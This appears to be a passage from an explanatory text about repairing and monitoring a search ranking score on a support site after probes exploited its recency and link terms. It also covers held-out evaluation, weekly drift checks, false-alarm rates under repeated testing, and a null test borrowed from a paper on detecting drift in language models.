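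On the support site, the team removes degree from the score and caps the recency term at 0.10 points. The date probes now succeed 6% of the time and the link probes 2%. A new search finds no other kind of probe above the pass mark, and the padding result still stands because the text-match model has not changed. On the reserved fresh queries, the repaired score gets 68% right and the current ranker 65%, with a margin of error of 1.2 points. The auditor approves the repaired score for half of the site's users and keeps the other half on the current ranker for comparison.

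Each week, the team has assessors label new queries. It also checks the average age of the top results and the share of them written by customers, and it will not use either figure to tune the weights.

With one test a week at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. After an alarm, the team therefore tests a second, independent sample and returns to the old ranker only if both results are significant. This lowers the chance of an unnecessary rollback during the year to about 12%.

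*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test to compare two samples from the same model. The team also runs one on the old ranker, repeatedly comparing its accuracy on two random samples of queries. If many more than 5% of these comparisons are significant, the significance test is underestimating the noise, and the team has to fix it before relying on its alarms.
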